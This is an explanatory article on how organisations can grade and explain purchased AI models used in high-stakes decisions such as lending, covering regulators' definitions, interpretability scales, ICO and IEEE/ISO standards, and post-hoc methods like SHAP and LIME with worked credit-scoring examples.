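# Interpretability levels for purchased AI models and the use of black-box systems in high-stakes decisions

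## What it means to buy a model one cannot fully understand

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) in their decisions license it from a vendor instead of building it. Banks license models that estimate credit risk, hospitals license models that flag patients at risk, and courts and welfare agencies buy similar tools. Some of these models are simple enough for a person to follow on paper. Others consist of millions or billions of numbers whose combined effect nobody can trace, and a vendor may keep even a simple model secret. The buyer therefore has to judge how much of the model it can understand, what the vendor can explain about the rest, and whether that is enough for the decision at hand.

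A lender might license a credit-risk model, which is a mathematical rule that uses facts about an applicant to estimate the risk that the applicant will not repay. Each fact, such as income or the number of missed payments, is called a feature. The vendor produced the rule by training, in which a computer program repeatedly adjusted the numbers inside the rule to make its estimates fit the record of past loans as closely as possible. If the list of features is *x* and the model is a function *f*, the score is *f*(*x*). The lender refuses an application when *f*(*x*) reaches a limit it has set. Its staff enter *x* and read *f*(*x*) without ever seeing *f*.

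Refusing a loan can leave someone without a home or the car they need to get to work. It is therefore a high-stakes decision, meaning one that can seriously affect a person's liberty, health, income, rights or access to essential services. Decisions about sentencing, medical treatment and the withdrawal of public benefits are also high-stakes. The lender must be ready to justify each refusal to the applicant and possibly to a regulator, and a score alone does little to justify it.

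### Interpretability and explainability

Suppose first that the vendor's model is a table of points (the numbers here are invented). Every applicant starts at 10. The table adds 15 for each missed payment in the past two years, adds 10 if debts exceed half a year's income, and subtracts 1 for each year in the current job. The lender refuses anyone who scores 40 or more. An applicant with two missed payments, heavy debts and three years in the job scores 10 + 30 + 10 − 3 = 47 and is refused. Anyone who can add can see where the 47 came from, and that one fewer missed payment would have brought the score down to 32, below the cutoff.

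If several hundred branching rules replace the table, each adding a fraction of a point depending on some combination of features, the same applicant may still get 47. A patient person could check the arithmetic line by line and still not understand why this applicant is a bad risk.

Interpretability is how far a person can understand the inner workings that produce a model's outputs. Explainability is how far someone can account for an output to a person, whether or not anybody understands those workings. The points table does well on both. It is an inherently interpretable model, meaning that its own structure shows how it reached an output. The larger model does badly on interpretability, but the lender can still explain it to some degree. For example, the lender could lower the number of missed payments in the application, run the model again and note how far the score falls. Explanations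 like this, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output, are called post-hoc explanations and are usually approximations.

These definitions follow *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. In the paper, interpretability answers the question "how did the model arrive at this output?" and explainability answers "why did the model produce this output?". An inherently interpretable model is always explainable on this account, but an explainable model need not be interpretable. The paper also treats both properties as matters of degree, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to settle for "yes, to a certain extent".

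Other bodies define explainability and interpretability differently. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, assigned the two questions the other way round in 2023, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out in a footnote. For NIST, explainability concerns how a system made a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the output means to the user. US bank regulators took a similar view in 2021, when they defined explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, instead focuses in its principles on whether the people affected by an outcome can understand how it came about.

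A lender that asks for "an explainable model" may get a description of how the model works internally from one vendor and a list of reasons for refusing a loan from another, and both vendors will have met the request as they read it. A buyer is safer stating in the tender which question the explanation must answer.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as this applicant's 47. A global explanation concerns the model's overall behaviour, such as which features matter most across all applicants and in which direction. The two can differ. Income, for example, may be the most important feature across all applicants but have played almost no part in one refusal.

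### Who needs to know what

At least five parties have an interest in the lender's model, and they need different things.

The vendor knows the most about the model and has the least need for a post-hoc explanation of the scores, though its developers want global explanations to find faults. The vendor also has a commercial reason to keep that knowledge private.

Before signing, the lender buying a model needs to know whether it works on the lender's own applicants, who may differ from the people in the vendor's training data, and under what conditions it fails. The lender or an independent party finds this out through validation, which tests whether the model is sound and works for its intended use. Validation calls for global explanations above all. As early as 2001, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, warned that a black box that bank staff did not understand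 well gave no confidence in the rating process. The warning appeared in a consultation paper on letting banks use their own internal ratings to set capital for credit risk.

Staff who use a model's output, such as loan officers, need some way to tell when to distrust a score, perhaps because the applicant's circumstances are unusual or an input is plainly wrong. They don't need to understand the theory of the model to do this. US supervisory guidance from 2011 included a similar expectation, that the business areas using a model should be able to question its assumptions when the outputs don't seem to make sense.

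The affected person, here the applicant, wants to know why the lender refused, whether the facts it relied on were right, and what would change the decision. These questions are local, meaning they concern her case alone, so a chart of the features that matter most across a million borrowers does not answer them.

The regulator needs global evidence to establish whether the lender has managed its risks, and may need explanations of single cases to establish whether it has treated applicants lawfully. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, in guidance summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, says that auditors and supervisors will need fuller technical information than policyholders. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues object that most existing requirements do not distinguish between these audiences. A vendor can therefore satisfy a general demand for "explanations" with material that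 is useful to only one of these parties.

### Secrecy, lack of skill and complexity

The reason the lender cannot understand the model determines what could be done about it. Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. The second is technical illiteracy, meaning that the reader lacks the skill to understand the system. The third comes from the nature of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they work.

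A secret model can be very simple. Suppose the vendor's product is the points table above, and the vendor treats it as a trade secret, so the lender sees only the output, 47. No research into explanation methods is needed, because the table already explains the result. The lender lacks access to it, and the remedy is for the vendor to disclose the table to the lender under a confidentiality clause, to an independent validator or to the regulator.

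A model can also be opaque because the reader lacks the skill to understand it. Suppose the vendor has given the lender the complete technical file for a model that is a standard statistical formula, including the weight of every feature on a logarithmic scale. The lender's validator reads the file easily, but the loan officer cannot read it at all. More disclosure would not help. The loan officer needs training, and the applicant needs an explanation in plain language, such as the example Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give: the lender would have approved the mortgage if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower.

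Neither more files nor a training course will solve the problem of complexity. The clearest example is a large language model (LLM), a very large neural network trained to predict text, which people use to answer questions, write and act. Some developers publish their LLMs' weights, the numbers produced by training. A lender with capable engineers could download such a model and inspect all of its billions of weights. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that it would still be hard to assess how the model will behave in future or to determine its capabilities and limits. The lender can choose a simpler model, rely on post-hoc explanations, or test the model's behaviour and trust the results.

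Secrecy can be much easier for a buyer to overcome than complexity. Suppose a lender buys a model that uses twenty yes-or-no features and adds up points for them. If the licence allows test queries, the lender can recover the entire secret points table with 21 made-up applications: one with every answer set to "no", and one for each feature set to "yes" by itself. If the features can interact in any way, so that the effect of a missed payment depends on the other nineteen answers, the lender may need to test every possible combination, which takes 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, queries. It would then have a score for every combination but still not know the reasons behind the scores. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes.

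In disputes over AI, a "black box" is a model whose workings the buyer cannot understand because they are too complex, the vendor keeps them secret, or both. A model is not a black box just because the buyer lacks the skill to understand it, since the buyer can solve that problem alone by hiring someone. The double meaning causes some confusion in arguments. A vendor who says that "nobody can explain these models" may be describing a limit of the science or a secrecy clause in its own contract, and the buyer should find out which.

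### What buying adds

A lender that builds a complex model in-house may not fully understand its inner workings. But its developers chose the features, know where the training data came from and what they discarded, and can train a simpler model on the same data to measure how much accuracy the complexity adds. A lender that buys a model usually lacks this knowledge and cannot make that comparison. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that providers may be reluctant to explain how a proprietary model works or how they trained it, which obstructs the independent validation that some jurisdictions require.

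*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Among firms using AI or planning to, 46% reported only "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used, while 34% claimed "complete understanding". The two regulators attributed this largely to third-party models, which made up a third of all reported uses, up from 17% in 2022. Of the firms using AI, 81% applied at least one explanation method, so evidently a firm can use such methods and still not feel that it understands what it has bought.

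For the 2024 figures, the regulators asked each firm about all its AI together, whether built in-house or bought, so the case for blaming purchased models rests on respondents' comments rather than a separate measurement. The next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), measured the two separately. According to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026), 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% reported deep knowledge of third-party systems. For the latter, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements. The lender in the example would therefore have the vendor's assurances and perhaps a right to compensation, but neither would explain to an applicant why she was turned down.

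Purchased systems also account for a growing share of the AI that firms use where they have most at stake. Wraight reports that they make up 39% of all reported AI systems and 53% of "high-materiality" systems, with the latter share up from 35% in 2024. However, DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that only 105 of the 196 responding firms completed the full survey, and that the regulators warned that changes in respondents and scope limit comparison with earlier years. The regulators' 2024 definition of materiality also concerns a system's impact, which firms could judge by money exposed, number of customers or effect on their own solvency, so it overlaps with high-stakes decisions about individuals but is not the same. The gap between 77% and 24% is more reliable because both figures come from a single survey, although firms assessed their own "deep knowledge".

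Financial firms remain responsible for the models they buy, and generally have to meet the same standards of model risk management (the routines for checking, documenting and monitoring models) as for models they build. Wraight reports that 54% of respondents to the 2026 survey named applying these routines to vendor-supplied models as a difficulty. Supervisors have disagreed about what firms should do when they cannot carry out the routines in full, as the guidelines compared by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues in 2025 show. In their 2011 guidance, US supervisors accepted that a bank might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) and on benchmarking against other models. Japan's financial regulator conceded that validation might have to rest on the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates was much stricter, ruling that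 a firm must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. A lender that sees only inputs and scores could try to justify using a model under the American or Japanese approach, but under the Emirati rule it would have to get more information from the vendor or buy something else.

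## Grading models from highly interpretable to black box

Buyers commonly sort models into four grades of interpretability: high, medium, low and black box. These grades are not standardised, and no authoritative buyer's form seems to define all four.

The closest published scale comes from Hall and Gill (2019), in *An Introduction to Machine Learning Interpretability*, a practitioners' guide that O'Reilly produced with H2O.ai, a company that sells machine-learning software. The scale has three grades, based on the shape of the model's function. A function is linear in a feature if each extra unit of the feature changes the output by the same amount, and monotonic if increasing the feature only ever moves the output in one direction. Hall and Gill rate interpretability as high for linear, monotonic models, medium for nonlinear but monotonic models, and low for models that are neither linear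 nor monotonic. They call the scale a heuristic, and its grades have already changed once. Hall, Ambati and Phan (2017), in *Ideas on interpreting machine learning*, had described the nonlinear but monotonic models now rated medium as "highly interpretable".

Public purchasers tend to ask vendors to describe their models. Vendors completing Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet* describe the model's type, inputs, outputs, performance measures and update frequency. The Australian government's *Questions to ask AI suppliers* (2026) advises buyers to look for a practical explanation and not to settle for "trust us" responses. The Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank, contrasts "more transparent" systems, whose rules an operator can trace step by step, with "less transparent" ones in its *Appendix C* (2026). A lender could get all of this information and still have no agreed way to tell a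 model of medium interpretability from one of low interpretability. The table below is one workable version of the scale.

| Grade | What the buyer's specialist can do | Typical models |
|---|---|---|
| High | Work out any score by hand and see what every feature does | Scorecards, short rule lists, small decision trees |
| Medium | Read every part, usually with charts, without being able to hold the whole in mind | Generalised additive models, larger decision trees |
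| Low | Trace one score through the parts with software, but grasp the whole only through summaries | Random forests, boosted trees |
| Black box | Learn little or nothing from the inner workings, because they are too complex or the vendor withholds them | Neural networks, LLMs, any secret model |

A scorecard multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits the applicant determines the outcome.

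A generalised additive model (GAM) also adds up one contribution per feature, but it takes each contribution from a curve instead of a fixed weight. The curve for income might fall steeply at first and then flatten, because extra income matters less to someone who already earns a lot. The lender can print one curve per feature. A decision tree sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each answer determines the next question, until the applicant reaches an endpoint, or leaf, that holds a prediction. A tree with eight leaves fits on a page and deserves a high grade. If a tree has a hundred leaves, a validator can still read every branch but will struggle to say what the tree does overall.

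A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds or thousands of trees, each trained on a random selection of past cases and features. Boosted trees are trained one at a time, each to correct the errors left by the earlier ones, and the model sums their predictions. Every question in every tree still concerns a particular feature, which is the reason to grade these models low rather than black box, though it is a close call. A vendor can force boosted trees to be monotonic, so that an extra missed payment never lowers the estimated risk, and Hall and Gill would then grade them medium.

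A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the result on. Individual weights seldom correspond to anything a lender would recognise. An LLM is a very large network of this kind. It splits text into fragments called tokens, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. If a lender gives an LLM an applicant's bank statements and asks for a risk rating, it produces both the rating and any reasons in this way.

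### A scorecard worked by hand

Suppose the vendor's model is the following formula (the weights are invented):

log-odds of default = −3.0 + 2.0 × share of credit used + 0.5 × missed payments − 0.04 × years in job

The odds of default are the probability that the borrower defaults divided by the probability that she does not. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The lender converts log-odds *L* back into a probability by computing 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*L*</sup>). This type of model is called logistic regression.

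An applicant uses 90% of her available credit, has missed two payments and has been in her job for five years. Her log-odds are −3.0 + 1.8 + 1.0 − 0.2 = −0.4, which is a probability of about 40%. The lender refuses anyone at 30% or above, so it refuses her. If she had missed only one payment, her log-odds would be −0.9 and her probability about 29%, which is under the cut-off.

The lender can also work backwards. A probability of 30% corresponds to log-odds of about −0.85, so the applicant needs to lower hers by roughly 0.45. She cannot undo a missed payment, and relying on time in her job alone would take more than eleven years, but paying down her debts until she uses about two-thirds of her credit would be enough. A loan officer can work all this out exactly with a calculator.

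Lenders use models of this kind. FICO, the US credit-scoring company, trained its credit models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason, according to a FICO technical report cited in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). The features included the average age of the borrower's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments.

### The Information Commissioner's list

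The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists eleven techniques as broadly interpretable and four as broadly "black box" in *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*. The document is meant for organisations that buy models as well as those that build them.

Five of the interpretable techniques are forms of regression: linear regression, logistic regression, generalised linear models (which extend linear regression to outcomes such as counts), regularised regression (which shrinks or removes weak weights) and GAMs. The other six are:

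- decision trees
- rule lists and rule sets
- supersparse linear integer models, which are scorecards limited to a few whole-number points
- k-nearest neighbour, which predicts from the most similar past cases
- naïve Bayes, which combines a separate probability for each feature as if the features were independent
- case-based reasoning, which compares the applicant with typical examples.

The ICO's black-box categories include neural networks, support vector machines (which draw the widest possible boundary between two groups of cases), random forests, and ensemble methods, which combine several models. The four categories overlap because a random forest is an ensemble.

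The ICO's *Annexe 2* rates the interpretability of each technique in words. It places rule lists among the most interpretable. Random forests may have "very low levels" of interpretability, and for ensembles in general it depends on what they combine. The annexe does not name boosted trees, which would come under ensembles, and has no entry for LLMs.

That gap reflects the guidance's age. The ICO wrote it with The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and published it in May 2020 (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’*). In July 2026 it was still online, with a notice that the data-protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 were in force. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Part 2* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code, so a lender can cite the list as a regulator's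 view of good practice but is not legally obliged to use any of the techniques.

The ICO also says that regulated industries favour regression because many regression models are linear, monotonic and sparse. A sparse model has few enough features and interactions for a person to understand what each part does. These properties are more useful than the list because a buyer can check any model for them.

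The scorecard above is sparse, with three features, and monotonic, since more missed payments always raise the risk. It is linear only in the log-odds. A missed payment always adds 0.5 to the log-odds, but its effect on the probability varies. A missed payment accounts for 11 percentage points of the refused applicant's risk, while for someone new in a job who has used no credit, a first missed payment raises the risk from about 5% to about 8%. This is why the ICO rates logistic regression slightly below linear regression. Monotonicity is probably the most important of the three properties for a lender, because a model in which a fourth missed payment improved an applicant's chances would be hard to defend.

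### Lipton's three tests

A list of techniques works only if every model of a given type is about equally easy to understand. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) found little consensus on what interpretability is, and noted that researchers might just claim that some class of models, such as sparse linear models, is interpretable. Lipton disagreed with that approach, arguing that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a large enough one could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He proposed three separate tests instead.

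Simulatability applies to the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and weights and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation needed to produce the output. Lipton acknowledges that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is limited enough that people's judgments differ by only a few orders of magnitude.

Decomposability requires each input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive meaning, which rules out models built on anonymous or heavily processed features. Even with plain features, a validator who reads a single weight as a fact about the world can get the direction of a relationship wrong. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

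Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep neural networks. This matters to a lender whose vendor retrains the model every quarter, because it affects whether the new version could differ from the old one for no good reason.

Later writers have changed Lipton's tests in ways a buyer should watch for. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by all three, but it counts a model as algorithmically transparent if the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. A vendor could pass that version of the test by disclosing the formula and still fail Lipton's.

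*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, treats the tests as nested levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This is convenient for grading, but the nesting does not hold under Lipton's definitions. For example, a vendor's three-term formula with features called V1, V2 and V3 is simulatable because a clerk can compute every score, but it is not decomposable because the clerk may have no idea what the formula measures.

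### Four cases that break the scale

Suppose a vendor offers a lender a linear model with 3,000 features. It belongs at the top of the scale by type, and it passes Lipton's test of algorithmic transparency, but checking one score by hand would take more than eight hours at ten seconds per multiplication. Many of the features will also overlap, such as the number of late payments over six, twelve and twenty-four months, and the model may give one a positive weight and another a negative one. The lender can still list the largest contributions to a particular refusal exactly, because the contributions add up to the score. A fair grade is medium if the features have plain meanings and low if they do not.

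A decision tree that applies twelve tests to every applicant can have 4,096 leaves, too many for anyone to survey, yet only those twelve tests matter for a given applicant. Lipton suggested that simulatability may therefore need two versions, one for the size of the model and one for the work behind a single prediction. For the lender, the tree might deserve a low grade globally and a medium or high one locally. Greater depth eventually lowers the local grade too, because a list of sixty conditions does little to explain a refusal. The ICO warns that an excessively deep tree may lose much of both kinds of explainability.

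If the vendor sells the three-feature scorecard but withholds the formula and supplies only the probability, the scorecard is a black box to the lender, even though it would pass all of Lipton's tests if the lender could see it. A March 2025 draft technical specification from two international standards bodies (ISO/IEC, 2025) gives separate names to the two senses of "black box". A "closed box" is a system from which a user can obtain only the outputs, and an "opaque box" is one that is not interpretable from its own structure. The secret scorecard is closed but not opaque, so disclosing the formula would raise its grade. Disclosure would not raise the grade of a neural network, which is still opaque after it is published.

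The hardest commercial case is probably a black box sold with an explanation dashboard. Suppose the vendor's model has 800 boosted trees, and the dashboard lists the factors that mattered most to each score. That list may well improve the model's explainability, but not its interpretability. The ICO cautions that relying too heavily on such tools may mislead. Lipton warns that someone who tunes explanations to satisfy users may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but wrong ones.

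Under the ISO/IEC draft, a vendor could in good faith call such a screen an explanation. The draft allows an explanation to give either a "rationale", which is what the system based its decision on, or a "justification", which is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. Two missed payments might justify a refusal even if the model based the refusal on something else. The buyer should ask which of the two the dashboard displays, and should not raise the model's grade because of the dashboard.

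### IEEE 7001 and ISO/IEC TS 6254

Buyers lack an official scale, though two published standards could be mistaken for one. The first is IEEE 7001-2021, a free standard from the IEEE, an international engineering association. It sets numbered, "measurable, testable levels of transparency" for autonomous systems (IEEE, 2022). *IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper by members of the group that drafted the standard, explains how the levels work and includes loan recommendation systems in the standard's scope.

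Each system gets five ratings, one for each audience: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The ratings run from 0, for no transparency, to 5. In the draft's version for robots, a robot reaches level 1 for users if it has a user manual and level 2 if it has an interactive simulation. For level 3 it must be able to answer "why did you just do that?", and for level 4 "what would you do if…?". The drafters did not define level 5 for users. The scale for accident investigators starts with a recording device and by level 4 requires a log of the reasons for the robot's main decisions.

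These levels measure the information people receive, regardless of the type of model. The vendor of a neural network could earn level 1 for users by writing a good manual, while a vendor that kept its three-feature scorecard secret and supplied no manual would earn nothing. *IEEE P7001* lists as an open problem whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but can't understand how it behaves as a whole, as may happen with a deep neural network.

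A vendor's claim of compliance also gives the buyer very little information. Under the draft, a system complied if it reached level 1 for just one audience, and according to the paper, a bare statement of compliance would be misleading. A lender should ask for all five ratings. Even then, none of the five audiences quite matches the person affected by the decision. A refused applicant does not operate the system, and she has far more at stake than a bystander.

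ISO/IEC TS 6254, the finished version of the specification with the two kinds of box, is a catalogue of methods for making AI systems explainable, published in September 2025. It lists the "AI subject" as a separate stakeholder alongside users, developers, auditors and regulators. It classifies explanations by the audience's expertise, by scope, completeness and depth, and by form, such as numbers, pictures or text. It also groups the technical approaches, including post-hoc methods and inherently interpretable components. It is not meant for grading purchased models, although an informative annex discusses the extent of explainability. A lender could use the catalogue to specify the explanation it wants, and the IEEE's levels to check how much information each audience gets, but it would still have to grade the model itself.

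### What to record beside the grade

The hard cases suggest what a bare grade leaves out. Here is how a lender might record two of them, with invented details.

| | Secret scorecard | Boosted trees with dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Type and size | Logistic regression, 3 features, according to the vendor | 800 trees, 60 features |
| Meaning of the features | Plain | 52 plain, 8 combined by the vendor in ways it has not described |
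| What the lender can inspect | Scores only | All trees, under a confidentiality clause |
| Whole model | Black box; high if disclosed | Low |
| One decision | Black box; high if disclosed | Low |
| Explanation tool, not counted in the grade | None | Lists the main factors for each applicant; fidelity untested |

The row on inspection should name the people who have access. If the vendor shows the scorecard's formula to an independent validator but not to the lender's staff, the validator can give the model a high grade while it is still a black box to the loan officer. The lender should also record why it did not require a higher grade. *IEEE P7001* recommends something similar in its example of a hospital cleaning robot, whose designers must explain why the robot does not need each level of transparency they leave out.

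Finally, a grade applies to only one version of the model. A vendor can add 200 features or replace a scorecard with boosted trees in an ordinary update without changing the product's name. The ICO's checklist includes keeping a record of every update and how it affected the outputs, and Sacramento County asks vendors whether a customer may stay on the current version. A lender that cannot refuse an update should at least have the right to advance notice, so it can grade the new version before using it to reject applicants.

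## Explanation methods a vendor can supply for a predictive model

A lender whose model has a low or black-box grade has to account for individual refusals with post-hoc explanations. For models that predict from a fixed list of features (LLMs need different treatment), most methods work by changing the inputs and seeing how the outputs change. The lender can therefore often run these methods itself, provided the licence allows test applications and the lender fills in the features. If it sends only a name and address, and the vendor looks up the features in credit records, the lender cannot change one feature and run the model again. It then depends on the vendor for nearly every kind of explanation.

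Whichever method the vendor uses, the lender should ask about its fidelity, which is how closely the explanation matches what the model does. The ICO's *Task 3* suggests making fidelity the main goal when explaining a black box.

### SHAP

SHAP is a post-hoc explanation method that estimates how much each feature raised or lowered a model's output, such as one applicant's score. This type of explanation is called feature attribution. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that SHAP and feature importance were the most common explanation methods among UK financial firms in the regulators' 2024 survey.

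Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among the people who earned it. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compare it to paying staff. If a company knows the profit it would make with every possible combination of employees at work, it can pay each of them the average amount by which profit rises when that person joins. In SHAP, the features are the employees and the prediction is the profit. The share of feature *i* is

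φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's prediction when the features in *S* have the applicant's own values and all the others have stand-in values. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature *i* joins the set. The first bracket is a weight: if the features join one at a time in random order, it is the chance that exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. (|*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1.)

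Suppose an applicant has two risk factors, high credit use and missed payments, and the stand-in value for each is the absence of that factor. Two invented models predict the following default risks.

| Risk factors present | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| High credit use only | 20% | 30% |
| Missed payments only | 30% | 40% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |

In the first model, high credit use raises the prediction by 10 percentage points if it is added first (from 10% to 20%) and by 30 if it is added after missed payments (from 30% to 60%). The two possible orders have equal weight, so high credit use gets the average, (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points. Missed payments raise the prediction by 20 points if they are added first and by 40 if they are added second, so they get 30. SHAP values always add up with the starting value to the model's prediction, which for this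 applicant is 10% + 20% + 30% = 60%.

In the second model, high credit use adds 20 points and missed payments add 30, whichever is added first. The attributions are again 20 and 30, so a vendor's dashboard would show the same two bars for both models.

Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose risk is 35% or higher. The applicant can't erase her missed payments, but she can pay down her cards. Doing so lowers her risk from 60% to 30% under the first model, and she gets the loan, but only to 40% under the second, and the lender refuses her again. The first model adds 20 points when both factors are present. SHAP splits those points evenly between the factors, but removing either factor removes all 20. The attributions break down the score she received, but she can't work out from them what to change.

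Larger models have the same problem. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) shows that a feature with a large weight in the score may have no effect on the decision. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that for fairly flexible models, such as neural networks, SHAP may do no better than random guessing at tasks that include finding a change that would help an applicant, though they did not prove that this always happens. They propose defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it.

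*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that, for some models, no attribution method can both point applicants towards a change that helps and give nearly identical applicants nearly identical explanations. Suppose a model approves short loans and long loans but refuses those in between. Two nearly identical applicants just either side of the midpoint of the refused range need different advice, because one should shorten the loan and the other should lengthen it.

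Insurance supervisors suggest SHAP as a way to explain decisions to customers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an example from the supervisors' guidance in which an insurer tells a policyholder that driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. She might use these figures to spot a mistake in her driving record, but she cannot tell from them how much a different car would save her.

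### The choices behind a SHAP value

Attributions measure the difference from a starting point, called the baseline, which somebody has to choose. The baseline above was an applicant with neither risk factor. If the vendor keeps the first model and the same applicant but changes the baseline to a borrower with high credit use and no missed payments, the starting prediction is 20%. Missed payments then account for the whole 40-point difference, and high credit use gets zero because both people have it.

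Even the way a feature is coded can change its attribution. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a linear model in which, with an all-zero baseline, being male gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1. They recommend averaging over many real people instead of using a single baseline. The choice of people still affects what the attribution measures. For a refused applicant, recently approved applicants are probably the most natural comparison.

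SHAP's results also depend on how it handles correlated features. Suppose half of all applicants have missed a payment, and the same half have had a letter from a debt collector. The model ignores the letters and predicts a 30% risk for people with missed payments and 10% for everyone else, so the average is 20%. An applicant with both is 10 percentage points above average. One version of SHAP fills in unknown features at random from the whole population, and it assigns all 10 points to missed payments. Another version fills them in only from people who match the applicant on the features already known. The letter then implies a missed payment, so each feature gets 5 points, even though the model never uses the letter.

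Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between the versions should depend on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and used each version to rank every applicant's features. They then reset up to ten features to the average, starting with the highest ranked. Predicted risk fell much further with the version that gives unused features no credit. This is close to guaranteed in a linear model, because that version scores each feature by exactly the amount that resetting it removes. It is still the better version for explaining a refusal, since applicants cannot improve their result by changing a feature the model ignores. The version that shares credit is useful in validation because it can reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a characteristic the lender has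 excluded, such as ethnicity.

The credit-sharing version can also give strange results. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) applied it to a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features, and those seven still received non-zero attributions. They also showed that its basic form gives every feature an equal share if none of a person's values occurs anywhere else in the data, as can easily happen with exact incomes and balances. A vendor may cite Lundberg and Lee's proof that SHAP is the only attribution of its type with certain desirable properties, but the proof applies once somebody has chosen how to fill in the unknown features, and Sundararajan and Najmi found that different ways of doing this give very different results.

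Papers use the names of these versions inconsistently, so a buyer should ask the vendor how the tool fills in unknown features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues use "interventional" for the version that ignores correlations, as does *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses the same word for filling in features according to the causal links between them. Chen, Covert and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by calling the version that ignores correlations "marginal".

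The lender's access determines which algorithms it can run. An exact calculation with 60 features would generally involve 2<sup>60</sup> sets, more than a billion billion, so the software uses shortcuts. Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of the sets, and its results vary a little from run to run. It needs only queries, so a lender with query access can use it to check a sample of the vendor's figures independently. Tree SHAP is much faster but requires access to the trees. Along with the attributions, the vendor should supply their unit (percentage points or log-odds), the baseline, the treatment of correlated features, the algorithm and any sampling error.

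### LIME

LIME identifies the features that matter most in the immediate neighbourhood of one applicant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain any model from its outputs alone. The software creates thousands of variations on the applicant's file and runs the model on each. It gives more weight to the variations closest to the real file, then fits a simple model, usually a short linear formula, to the weighted results. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

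Σ<sub>*z*</sub> π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))<sup>2</sup> + Ω(*g*), where π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)<sup>2</sup> / σ<sup>2</sup>)

The squared term is the gap between the real model *f* and the simple model *g* on variation *z*. The weight π(*z*) shrinks as the distance *D* from the applicant's file *x* grows, and σ sets how fast. Ω(*g*) penalises complexity, often by capping the number of features. In 2016 a laptop could explain one prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 variations, in under three seconds.

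LIME's explanation can depend on how widely it varies the inputs. Suppose a tree-based model predicts a 20% risk for anyone using up to 80% of their credit and 40% for anyone above that, and the applicant uses 90%. If LIME varies credit use from 85% to 95%, the prediction doesn't change and credit use gets a weight of zero. If it varies credit use from 60% to 100%, credit use looks like a major cause of the refusal. Both explanations are accurate for their range, but only the wider one shows the applicant that paying down her debt would help.

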